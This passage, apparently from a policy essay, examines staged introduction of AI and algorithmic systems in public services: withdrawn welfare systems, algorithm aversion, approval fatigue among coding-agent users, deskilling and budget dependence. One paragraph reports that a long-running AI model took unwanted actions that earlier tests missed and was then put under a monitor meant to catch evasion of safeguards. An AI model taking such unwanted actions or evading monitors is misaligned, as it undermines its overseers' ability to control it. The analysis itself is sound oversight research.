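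In the live pilot of 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the official entry in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model led to more investigations than before and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had reversed and now disadvantaged Dutch citizens. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he had stopped the pilot.

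The decision came three or four months after live testing ended. The city put its costs at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The testing also burdened some applicants, because an investigation can delay a payment and investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes.

Austria's regulator stepped in even earlier. The public employment service had developed a system that sorted job-seekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, and planned to concentrate expensive support on the middle group. Training places are scarce, so this was an allocation system. National use was due to begin in January 2021, but in August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited it for lack of a sufficient legal basis. A federal court overturned the ban that December. Three years later, the supreme administrative court set aside that judgment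 and sent the case back. Counsellors were supposed to have the final say, so after the SCHUFA ruling much depended on how strongly they would draw on the score.

The employment service paid for a system it could not use as planned. A legal dispute that begins before the national launch does far less harm than one about a system already sorting everybody. But if the system would have directed training to people who would have benefited more from it, those people also lost out during those years.

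OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how an organisation can restore a system after demoting it, though the case did not involve allocation. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model that works on its own for long periods after staff saw it take unwanted actions, during limited internal use, that earlier tests had not revealed. The company then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session until the user has looked at it.

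Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored only limited access, and in July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

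This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the length of the pause. The replay was also weaker than a fresh test, because the model might not repeat the same action and the engineers had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. The invented city could likewise run a repaired system on the files it got wrong, but it should also test the system on new files before restoring control.

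### Systems that grew while the problems continued

Indiana introduced its welfare automation region by region, but kept expanding it after the first region went badly. Justice David (2016) set out the history for the state's supreme court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, under which a website, call centres and central processing would replace meetings with local caseworkers. Problems appeared immediately in the 12 pilot counties, including late decisions and staff who did not follow procedures. The state still approved further expansion, until the system covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties.

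Senior Indiana officials had reasons to think the IBM welfare contract was working. In October 2008 the official in charge of the welfare division gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. Floods and a recession explained part of the backlog, and the state had expanded IBM's work 11 times. Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* put the share of mishandled claims at 18.2%, up from 4.38% before the contract.

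The expansion stopped in February 2009. IBM agreed a plan of corrections in July, and in September the state decided to return eligibility decisions to local offices. It sent notice on 15 October and ended the contract on 14 December, almost three years after signing it. Meanwhile, a federal agency had received complaints of long delays, wrongful removals from benefits and refusals that didn't properly explain the right to appeal.

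The courts took another decade to settle who would pay. Law360 (2012) reported that the trial judge blamed both sides and awarded IBM $12 million, for a total of $52 million. The supreme court reversed the central finding in 2016. *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), its second decision, left IBM owing $128 million in damages, less about $49.5 million that the state owed for equipment and the transfer of contracts. The judgment did nothing for people who had gone without benefits. In a partial dissent, Justice Slaughter objected that IBM was paying for a replacement more expensive than the system it had agreed to build. He warned that suppliers might charge Indiana more in future to cover that risk.

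Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for longer and did far more damage. It used a simple calculation, not a modern AI system, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The method, income averaging, assumed that a person's income arrived evenly over a period. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then have no income and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives them A$1,000 for every fortnight, so an honest claimant seems to have hidden earnings.

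The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015. By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was by then under heavy public criticism, but the government continued until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. A Federal Court case that found the scheme unlawful ended it. The next government, led by the rival party, claims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that ministers ignored warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years, and that the scheme had more than 500,000 victims.

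Reuters (2025) put the total for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the last A$475 million on 23 June 2026, more than six years after the averaging stopped. Paying it out will also cost up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports. Reuters also reports the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme caused several suicides, which no settlement can reverse.

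### What separated quick reversals from slow ones

The size of the live trial made a large difference to how hard the system was to withdraw. Amsterdam's officials reviewed the evidence after 1,600 applications, when caseworkers still knew how to run the old process. Indiana had moved most of its counties to the new system before it turned back, and the system that replaced it needed more staff and office space. Each expansion affected more people and made a mistake harder to admit.

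In the quick cases, the burden of proof was also on those who wanted to keep the system. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot conceded that the city could not say definitively that the model was not discriminating, and that was enough to end the pilot. Indiana could have ended its contract with IBM for any reason, but to end it on the ground that IBM was at fault, the state had to prove a breach that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". The parties spent years arguing over that phrase. A public body that buys a system should secure the right to suspend it at low cost without having to prove that anyone is at fault.

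Another weakness of Indiana's contract was that its financial penalties for inaccurate processing applied only once the system had reached its final stage in all counties, which never happened. The strictest measures were therefore missing during the expansion, when they would have been most useful. Triggers for demotion should apply from the first live case, even if the thresholds are looser at the start.

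Whether a system is stopped also depends on who can stop it and what they stand to lose. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed such bias, so continuing was the greater political risk for him. Robodebt was meant to recover money for the government that ran it, and a court, not ministers, eventually stopped it. In Austria too, the body that halted the system was independent of the one that wanted to use it.

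Five cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and they all involve systems that somebody stopped. Amsterdam may have acted quickly mainly because the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government two years earlier. Acting quickly is also not always a sign of good judgement. Amsterdam returned to a process that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

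The pilot's managers had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Part of the problem looked easy to fix. The model's threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias was harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two over the same months. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications.

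Amsterdam could have moved Smart Check back to the tracking stage instead of continuing the live pilot or scrapping the model. A year of tracking would have given the managers their 12 months without exposing any applicant to the model's mistakes. The city could also have measured the caseworkers' bias on the same files. But it would have had to pay for the extra year and keep processing personal data for a model that many benefit recipients opposed, so its decision to end the project was defensible.

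## Whether experience with a system earns trust

A council representing Amsterdam's benefit recipients opposed Smart Check before the city had tried the model on any live applications, so there was no record yet that could have won them over. Supporters of gradual introduction expect people to accept a system once they have seen it do well. What people see depends on their role. In the invented rent fund, each of eight officials sees about 1,250 recommendations a year, while an applicant usually sees one letter and most residents see only what the local news reports.

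### Officials who see the system make a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people remain willing to use an algorithm after watching it work. Participants predicted either how successful business students had been or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four of the five experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Those who saw results went through 10 or 15 rounds and learned the right answer after each one. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine a cash bonus.

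The model was more accurate in every experiment, and 83% of the participants who saw both had watched it beat the human. They were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. The last column of the table gives the strength of the link between seeing the model perform and betting on it as φ = √(χ²/N), calculated from the published test results. A φ of 0 means no link, and 1 means the two groups made completely opposite choices.

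| Participants | Task | How much larger the human's average error was | Link between seeing both and rejecting the model (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Students; own forecasts or the model's | 21% | 0.38 |
| 206 | The same, with three ways of calculating the bonus | 27% | No comparison group |
| 410 | Airline passengers; own forecasts or the model's | 96% | 0.12 |
| 1,036 | A repeat of the airline experiment | 93% | 0.15 |
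| 354 | Students; another person's forecasts or the model's | 21% | 0.23 |

The effect was moderate in the first experiment and small in the two where the model far outperformed people. It also looked weaker when the alternative was someone else's forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, a description that largely fits the rent fund's officials.

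Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing human forecasts did not consistently reduce confidence in them, even though they were less accurate than the model's. When people had equal confidence in both, most chose the human.

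Participants were right to lose some confidence in the model, but they should have lost some in themselves too. The researchers had told them that thoughtful analysts built the model, and they then saw it miss a student's rank by about 23 percentile points on average. An official who has seen no figures may similarly expect a new system to be nearly perfect. Before the advisory stage begins, the city should therefore tell officials how often they and the system each erred during tracking. This may not be enough, since participants who saw both sets of errors side by side still preferred the human.

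People who have not seen an algorithm fail can be favourable to it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and noted that the influential evidence of aversion comes from people who had seen an algorithm err. The two findings are compatible, since trust could start high and drop at the first visible mistake. The early weeks of the advisory stage are therefore a poor time to ask officials whether they want to keep the system.

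However, the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues gave people only minutes of experience, on tasks where almost every forecast was visibly wrong by some amount. If the system in the invented fund got 1% of its recommendations wrong, each official would receive 12 or 13 bad ones a year among more than 1,200 good ones. The experiments did not test whether aversion would last through such a year.

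### Letting people adjust the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same team looked for a remedy. Across three experiments, participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference persisted even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make, which suggests that people care more about having some control than about how much they have.

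An advisory system could offer something similar, for example by letting officials in the invented fund move a household one category up or down if they give a fact from the file as the reason. This would probably make officials more willing to use the system, but it would not show that they should use it. In these experiments the algorithm was better than its users, so anything that made people choose it was likely to help. The same feature might make officials just as comfortable with a system that was worse than they are.

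Adjusting an allocation also affects other applicants. An official who moves one household into the clear group leaves one fewer grant for the lottery, whereas a participant who changes a forecast in a forecasting game risks only his own bonus. The city should therefore count each adjustment as an override and check it in the same way, including for differences between groups of applicants.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

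Some of the best data on long experience comes from programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of the company's own agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupted also rose, from 5% among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

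Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer supervision. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so they have little need to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks. Part of the rise in automatic approval may only mean that users found the setting, since manual approval was then the default. The trends probably also reflect dropout, since people who disliked the agent would have quit long before their 750th session.

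Interruptions are also only a small share of users' corrections to an agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts, usually once the agent had finished. Correcting work afterwards suits programming better than rent grants, because users can test code and often undo a change before anyone else depends on it.

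Trust varies a good deal from person to person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. About half gave high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% for planning and 39% for security and compliance. But differences between developers explained much more of the variation than differences between activities did. If the rent fund's officials vary as much, one could read a recommendation carefully while another only glances at it. The city would need to look at how carefully each official checks recommendations, as well as the average across officials.

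A later study from the same company is less encouraging about the effects of experience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

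Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it used these results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and those who got through 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. Even so, the decline is large, and one would expect a decline after a long run of harmless requests.

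The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but 3% of its individual permission requests. People apparently still examine something that looks like a real choice. The invented fund could have each official decide five complete files, and could audit the rest separately, instead of asking her to approve about 25 routine recommendations a week.

### How a quiet run misleads

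Trust is useful only if it matches how reliable the system is, a match called calibration. A long run without errors should raise trust, but can easily raise it too far.

Suppose an official in the invented fund has checked 250 recommendations thoroughly and found nothing wrong. If she began by treating all error rates as equally plausible, then after n correct cases

chance that the next m cases are all correct = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

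For the next file alone, this probability is 251/252, or 99.6%. For the 7,600 refusals the fund makes in a year, the same evidence gives 251/7,851, or about 3%. The official reviews files one at a time, so the first figure matches her experience and feels close to certainty. The city has to consider the second figure before it lets the system refuse a year's applicants.

If the 251st recommendation is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%. The city might still demote the system because of the harm that one error could do. But the official would be mistaken to switch from thinking the system flawless to thinking it useless, since the evidence supported neither view.

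Her impression will be further off if she checks less carefully as the months pass. She can react only to the errors she notices:

rate of errors noticed = e × c

Suppose the share of recommendations that are wrong, e, stays at 1%, while the share of those errors that she catches, c, falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The errors she notices fall from 1.7 to 0.5 per 1,000 recommendations. To her, the system's error rate seems to have dropped by about 70%, although the system hasn't changed. That gives her a reason to check even less, which makes the system look better still. Among officials using the same system, it will look most accurate to the least attentive.

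For this reason, officials' confidence should not count as evidence at a gate, but the city can measure and correct it. Every few months, the city could ask each official how many of the next 1,000 recommendations she expects to be wrong, then compare her answer with the blind review. It should ask about different kinds of file separately, as the next table shows.

| Invented file type | Recommendations | Wrong in the blind review | Wrong according to the official's 1% estimate |
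|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tenancies | 950 | 4 (0.4%) | 9.5 |
| Sublet rooms | 50 | 6 (12%) | 0.5 |
| All files | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 |

Her overall estimate is exactly right, but she trusts the system far too much with sublet rooms, where most of the errors are, and slightly too little everywhere else. Telling her that the system is 99% accurate would reinforce this mistake. It would be more useful for her to know that it gets about one sublet room in eight wrong, because she would then see where to spend her time.

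The planted errors from the advisory stage can also show whether she is checking less carefully over time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The rent fund could place some planted errors at the start of a shift and others at the end, and repeat the test in the first and twelfth months, because a single annual catch rate of 11% could reflect either steady checking or a fall from 17% to 5%.

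### Applicants, who see one decision

A programmer's growing confidence in a coding agent is very weak evidence of how a rent applicant will feel. The programmer chose the tool, sees what it produces and can stop it or switch to another. If it fails, he suffers much of the harm himself. The applicant did not choose the system and has nowhere else to apply. Officials are in between, since they gain plenty of experience with the system but someone else can lose a home when it errs.

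Most applicants also can't match their trust to the system's reliability, even if they want to. One letter is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, and a refused household can't tell whether the fund applied its criteria correctly to everyone else. Applicants do know whether they received the money, and this is likely to influence how they judge everything else.

Studies of courts support that expectation. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites several which found that people who disapprove of a judge's decision tend to regard the judge or court as less legitimate. It is less clear whether this effect is stronger when a machine makes the decision. The paper also cites Waldman and Martin (2022), who found that human mistakes reduced a decision-maker's perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic mistakes did. Algorithm aversion would suggest the opposite,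 though Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who choose a tool, not people subject to its decisions.

The effect of the outcome can swamp any survey of applicants. Suppose 80% of the households that receive a grant from the invented fund call the process fair, compared with 30% of those that receive nothing. With 2,000 grants and 8,000 households left without one, the overall figure is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

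If the city doubled the number of grants, the figure would rise to 50% even though the process was the same. A manager could then present the effect of a larger budget as growing trust in the AI system. The city should report results separately for households that received grants and those that received nothing, and it should seek out the latter, since they may be less inclined to answer.

The lottery offers a better measurement because its 400 winners and 400 losers differ only by luck. The gap between their ratings shows how much the outcome alone affects perceived fairness. The invented fund also reserves some eligible files at random for officials, which allows a similar comparison between human and automatic decisions. But that comparison would mostly involve households that received a grant, because the system never refuses anyone. It wouldn't show whether people resent a refusal more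 when it comes from software, and the city shouldn't start issuing automatic refusals just to find out.

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, 2024) reports interviews with 20 people in Norway about a prototype of an AI-supported welfare service. Interviews are a good way to learn what a rating scale misses, such as what explanations people want and what worries them. But these interviews can't show how trust changes after a real award or refusal, because a prototype has no track record and the participants had nothing at stake.

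### How much machine involvement the public accepts

Researchers usually divide perceived legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy is about whether citizens' views count, throughput legitimacy is about whether the process is fair and open, and output legitimacy is about whether the results are good. All three describe what people believe, not whether the decision-maker has a right to decide.

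Lünich and colleagues measured how people rated input, throughput and output legitimacy in an experiment with 1,205 people in Germany. Each participant read about one of two ways to choose sites for wind turbines. Either an AI system proposed sites using technical data and information about local opinion, or a citizens' council proposed them. A public authority made the final decision in both cases. Participants rated the council slightly higher on input legitimacy, but the researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security made no significant difference to these comparisons.

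This is mildly encouraging for the advisory stage, but, as Lünich and colleagues point out, the experiment compared two whole arrangements, one with AI and one with a citizens' council, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. Participants also saw less contrast between the two than the researchers intended. On a five-point scale, they rated technology's role at about 3.6 in the AI version and 3.2 in the other, and this small gap may have hidden a real difference in their reactions. The result agrees with an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Starke and Lünich (2020), on AI in European Commission decisions. That experiment found no difference between human and AI-supported decisions in throughput legitimacy or perceived results, but people preferred either one to AI deciding alone.

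Similarly, British respondents in the three studies behind *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They also considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content, and thought it contributed more to good results than to a fair process or to giving the public a say.

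Turning these preferences into a maximum share of machine involvement would be useful, but "share" can mean several things. A system might contribute a quarter of the score in every application, or decide a quarter of the applications alone, and people who accept the first might well reject the second. People's answers also depend on what a survey asks. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions, yet participants in their own experiment rated a specific AI-supported process almost as highly as the alternative. People asked the general question may imagine a machine replacing parliament.

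For the invented fund, the British results suggest that residents would accept automatic completeness checks more easily than an AI system choosing between preventing evictions and helping the worst-off. The city could ask them directly, describing each task and who would make the final decision.

Support in principle can weaken when people would be directly affected. Lünich and colleagues note that about 50% of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 metres of their home. Although this example doesn't involve AI, it is a reason to be careful with a city-wide poll. Most residents will never apply for an emergency rent grant, so a large majority could approve of automatic decisions that most applicants oppose.

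No published study appears to have followed the same public through all three stages. Experiments such as the German one ask people once about a process they have only read about, so nobody yet knows whether public trust grows as a system moves from tracking to advice and then to control. A proper test would question the same residents and applicants before the tracking stage and again during each later stage. It would also need a similar city without the system for comparison, because attitudes to AI change for other reasons. The German participants, for example, answered in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made AI systems familiar to a much wider public.

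Such a study would have to make sure that people knew what the system had done. A silent trial is hidden from the public by design, and when an official signs a decision the system recommended, the letter looks much the same as before. If the city introduces each stage without announcing it, the system may build up a long track record that the public knows nothing about. Publishing the audit results would change that, though experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that news of errors could reduce trust even when the system makes fewer errors than officials do. The city should still publish the results, alongside the officials' error rate, because people can't judge how far to trust the system if its mistakes are hidden.

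## Whether gradual introduction creates dependence

The invented city could publish every audit, keep its officials' expectations accurate, and still find after five years that it depends on the system too much to switch it off. Lost skills, staff cuts, contracts and pressure to remove reviewers can all cause this dependence. They can occur even if the system makes no mistakes, and most are more likely when it rarely fails.

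### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres for three months before and three months after they introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed without it.

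| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. However, Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose by more than 70%, and the extra patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not measure. Busier doctors may also have hurried when withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks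 data on how long they spent doing this.

The last row of the table strengthens the suspicion that the patients had changed. An earlier randomised trial found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped the Polish doctors as much and their skill hadn't declined, they would have found growths in about 21% of the later patients when working without AI (25.3% ÷ 1.2). They found them in 22.4%, so on this reading they lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already grown used to it. Their data can't show which reading is right, and they call for randomised trials that could.

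Even if the fall is real, three months is a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. A lapse in attention is more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less focused and less motivated when the AI is off. The cause matters for the remedy, because a few days of practice may restore attention, while lost knowledge can take much longer to rebuild. The evidence from colonoscopy is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, takes that study's results as a reassuring sign.

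### Accountants who forgot what the software did

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a slower and more complete loss of skill at an accounting firm in northern Europe. From 2008 the firm used software to calculate how much value its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year, for both accounts and tax. The software was accurate and up to date with the law, and its reports looked like the official tax form. It could also show how it reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge current, and it encouraged the others to attend outside training but did not require it.

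In 2015 managers decided to remove the software to simplify the firm's systems. The expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants hadn't known that the software did this for them. The firm had to call in the software supplier's consultants to trace the errors. It then made training compulsory, ran workshops on example cases and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, their skills were clearly improving.

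This account relies on interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves, so it can't show how common such losses are. But it shows how one can happen without anyone being careless at the start. The accountants had no reason to check the calculations because the reports were accurate, and without checking they forgot how the calculations worked. Their managers saw time saved and no errors, so they had no reason to enforce the training.

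Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the work in depth. Ordinary staff turnover would create the same problem at the invented fund. If one of its eight officials leaves each year, about half the team will be new after five years, and the newcomers may never have sorted an application without the system.

A manager can look for signs of this while the system is still running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest checking whether staff know what the system is doing, keep up with the rules and examine its output, since these are easier to observe than skill. After the removal, the head of the accounting unit asked where certain figures in a tax report came from, and an accountant replied that they came from the software's report. An official has the same problem if their only reason for calling a household a clear award is that the screen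 shows it as one.

### Practice and takeover drills

Bainbridge warned that people who are out of practice still have to take over when something unusual happens. In the invented fund, officials are most likely to have to take over when applications surge or the system mishandles a new form. They would then face more files than normal, and harder ones.

Regular work without the system is the obvious remedy. If the invented fund withholds advice on 1,000 applications a year, each of its eight officials decides 125 unaided. Suppose an application takes 10 minutes with advice and 15 without. The practice then takes about 83 extra hours a year, which costs about €3,300 at €40 an hour. Officials get much less practice in the control stage, because the 10% of eligible awards reserved for them comes to only 15 ordinary awards each a year. The city should reserve more once the system has been in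 control for a year or two.

Routine practice keeps individuals competent, but the city also needs a takeover drill to test whether the organisation can take over. In the drill, the city stops using the system without warning, and staff carry on with the rules and the original documents. This can reveal that nobody has the password for the payment software, or that officials can open the documents only through the supplier's screen. The files should include some difficult ones from a past surge, because handling a quiet day's cases is poor preparation for a crisis.

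At 1,000 decisions a month, one drill day involves about 48 decisions and 12 hours of work. Four drills a year cost under €2,000. Drills can also harm applicants if officials are less accurate than the system. If the officials' error rate were half a percentage point higher, the four days would add about one wrong decision a year. The city can reduce this risk by running the system silently during the drill and having a second official check every disagreement before the letters go out.

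Neither the colonoscopy study nor the accounting case tested a remedy. The Decoder reports that experts want performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI, as well as more rigorous studies. The argument for drills therefore rests mainly on common sense, and the city should record whether its officials' results improve from one drill to the next.

### When the savings enter the budget

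Skilled officials can't take over if the city no longer employs them. Suppose the system saves officials 150 of the 250 hours they spend each month on the invented fund's decisions, and the finance department cuts €72,000 a year from the budget. From then on, demoting the system would require new money, which the council would have to take from another service, probably in the same week that residents learned of the system's failure.

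There is little evidence on how often gradual introduction creates dependence. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* mentions that the chief information officer of the US National Nuclear Security Administration expects gains from AI to lead to workforce cuts. This forecast doesn't show whether the agency could still manage without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how capacity could shrink even earlier, through "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train staff for it and workers have less reason to learn it. A rent fund could therefore lose its future experts during the tracking stage, before the system has decided anything.

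Early signs of dependence include vacancies that stay open "until the system is ready" and a budget that already counts savings from a stage the system hasn't reached. The city could refuse to book any savings until the system's authority has come up for renewal once, which in this example means giving up €72,000 for a year. After that, it could move some officials to related work, such as housing advice, on the condition that they return when the fund needs them. Keeping five of them in practice, at 40 hours a year each, would cost €8,000.

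### Contracts, data formats and borrowed results

The accounting firm's managers did not realise how much of the work the software did until they removed it. The knowledge behind that work belonged to the supplier, which delivered it through updates. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that a firm in this position has less control over its operations and less bargaining power.

A weaker bargaining position can raise the price the city pays. If leaving its supplier would cost the invented city €120,000, the supplier could charge up to €40,000 a year more than an equally good rival over a three-year contract before switching would save money. This can happen even if the supplier behaves well, because the cost of leaving rises each time the city adapts a form or a database to the system.

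Other departments can make switching off the system more disruptive without telling the fund. The invented city's housing office might start using the system's eviction estimates to decide whom to call first, and the legal aid service might copy the housing office's list. If the city then switched off the system, two services that never tested it would stop working properly. Both services would also have based decisions partly on the estimates, although the system had passed no gate for those decisions.

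The accountants were lucky that they could still open old client records in an offline version of the software and use them to work out how it had calculated the figures. The city shouldn't rely on luck. Its contract should give it a copy of all records in a format that ordinary software can read, and staff should try once a year to process a few files from that copy. The city also needs a list of everyone who uses the system's results, and a rule that nobody else gets access. In the example, the yearly trial might take 50 hours and cost €2,000. The rule would cause more inconvenience, because other departments would sometimes have to wait for useful information.

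### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

Review can come to look wasteful even if reviewers work as fast as before. Suppose that in the invented fund a clerk spends 45 minutes gathering the documents for an application and an official spends 15 minutes reviewing it, so review takes a quarter of the total time. If the system cuts the clerk's part to one minute, review takes 15 of the 16 minutes, or 94%, and anyone who wants to speed up the fund further will look for ways to shorten the review.

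Ankur Saini, the chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, made this argument openly in 2026. One of those units carries out about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, and the agency believes that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. Saini wants AI agents to request documents from carriers and take over other low-risk tasks. According to FedScoop, he told a conference that if people stay in the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor". He also said that the government must be able to explain its decisions, and proposed handing over only benign ones. Officials from other agencies disagreed, and one from the Department of Energy said her office would never take people out of the process.

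Saini has a point, since carriers that nobody inspects and rent applicants whose files wait in a queue receive no human attention. Pressure can also come from the reviewers, as it did when Google's data-centre operators grew tired of entering the system's settings by hand.

But the usual measure of whether review is worthwhile, the cost per error found, becomes misleading once reviewers stop paying attention. If 1% of the invented fund's recommendations are wrong and officials catch 40% of those errors, they find one error in every 250 files, at a cost of about €2,500. If they catch only 10%, each error found costs about €10,000. Review now looks four times as expensive, although the system makes as many errors as before and more of them reach applicants. A manager could easily conclude that the system no longer needs reviewers. Planting errors in the files would show her that reviewers are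 finding fewer errors because they miss more, not because the system has improved.

A reviewer may also do useful work that nobody has listed. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that automatic renewals could remove an occasion for preventive care, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. An official reading a rent application might notice that the family qualifies for another benefit. Before ending a review, the city could ask officials to record for a month everything they do with each file besides approving or refusing it.

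The best protection is to limit the system's caseload to what the available reviewers can handle, so that a growing caseload can't reduce the time they have for each file. This slows the service whenever reviewers are short, and some households can't wait. The worst outcome is a review that still exists on paper but lasts ten seconds, so if a review isn't worth doing, the city should end it openly, with a gate beforehand and audits afterwards.

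### How scope grows in small steps

The system's operating limits face the same upward pressure. Suppose the invented city may raise the €1,500 limit on automatic awards by up to 10% a quarter without a new gate, because such a small change seems harmless. After eight quarters the limit would be about €3,200, which is more than the fund's largest grant. The system would then be deciding awards of every size, based on a track record that covers only small ones.

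To prevent this, the city can measure each change against the limits that last passed a gate rather than last quarter's limits. A total increase of more than 10% would then require new evidence. For clear awards, passing a new gate takes at least 598 error-free cases, or about 150 hours of checking, so the city would probably make fewer and larger changes. This is an advantage because large changes are harder to make unnoticed.

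A system's scope can also exceed the evidence for it from the first day. Utah's pilot covers 192 medicines, according to Stanford Law School, but its first phase has only 250 patients, an average of 1.3 per medicine if each renews one. Adding another medicine to such a long list would look trivial, however risky it was.

### Many sensible handovers

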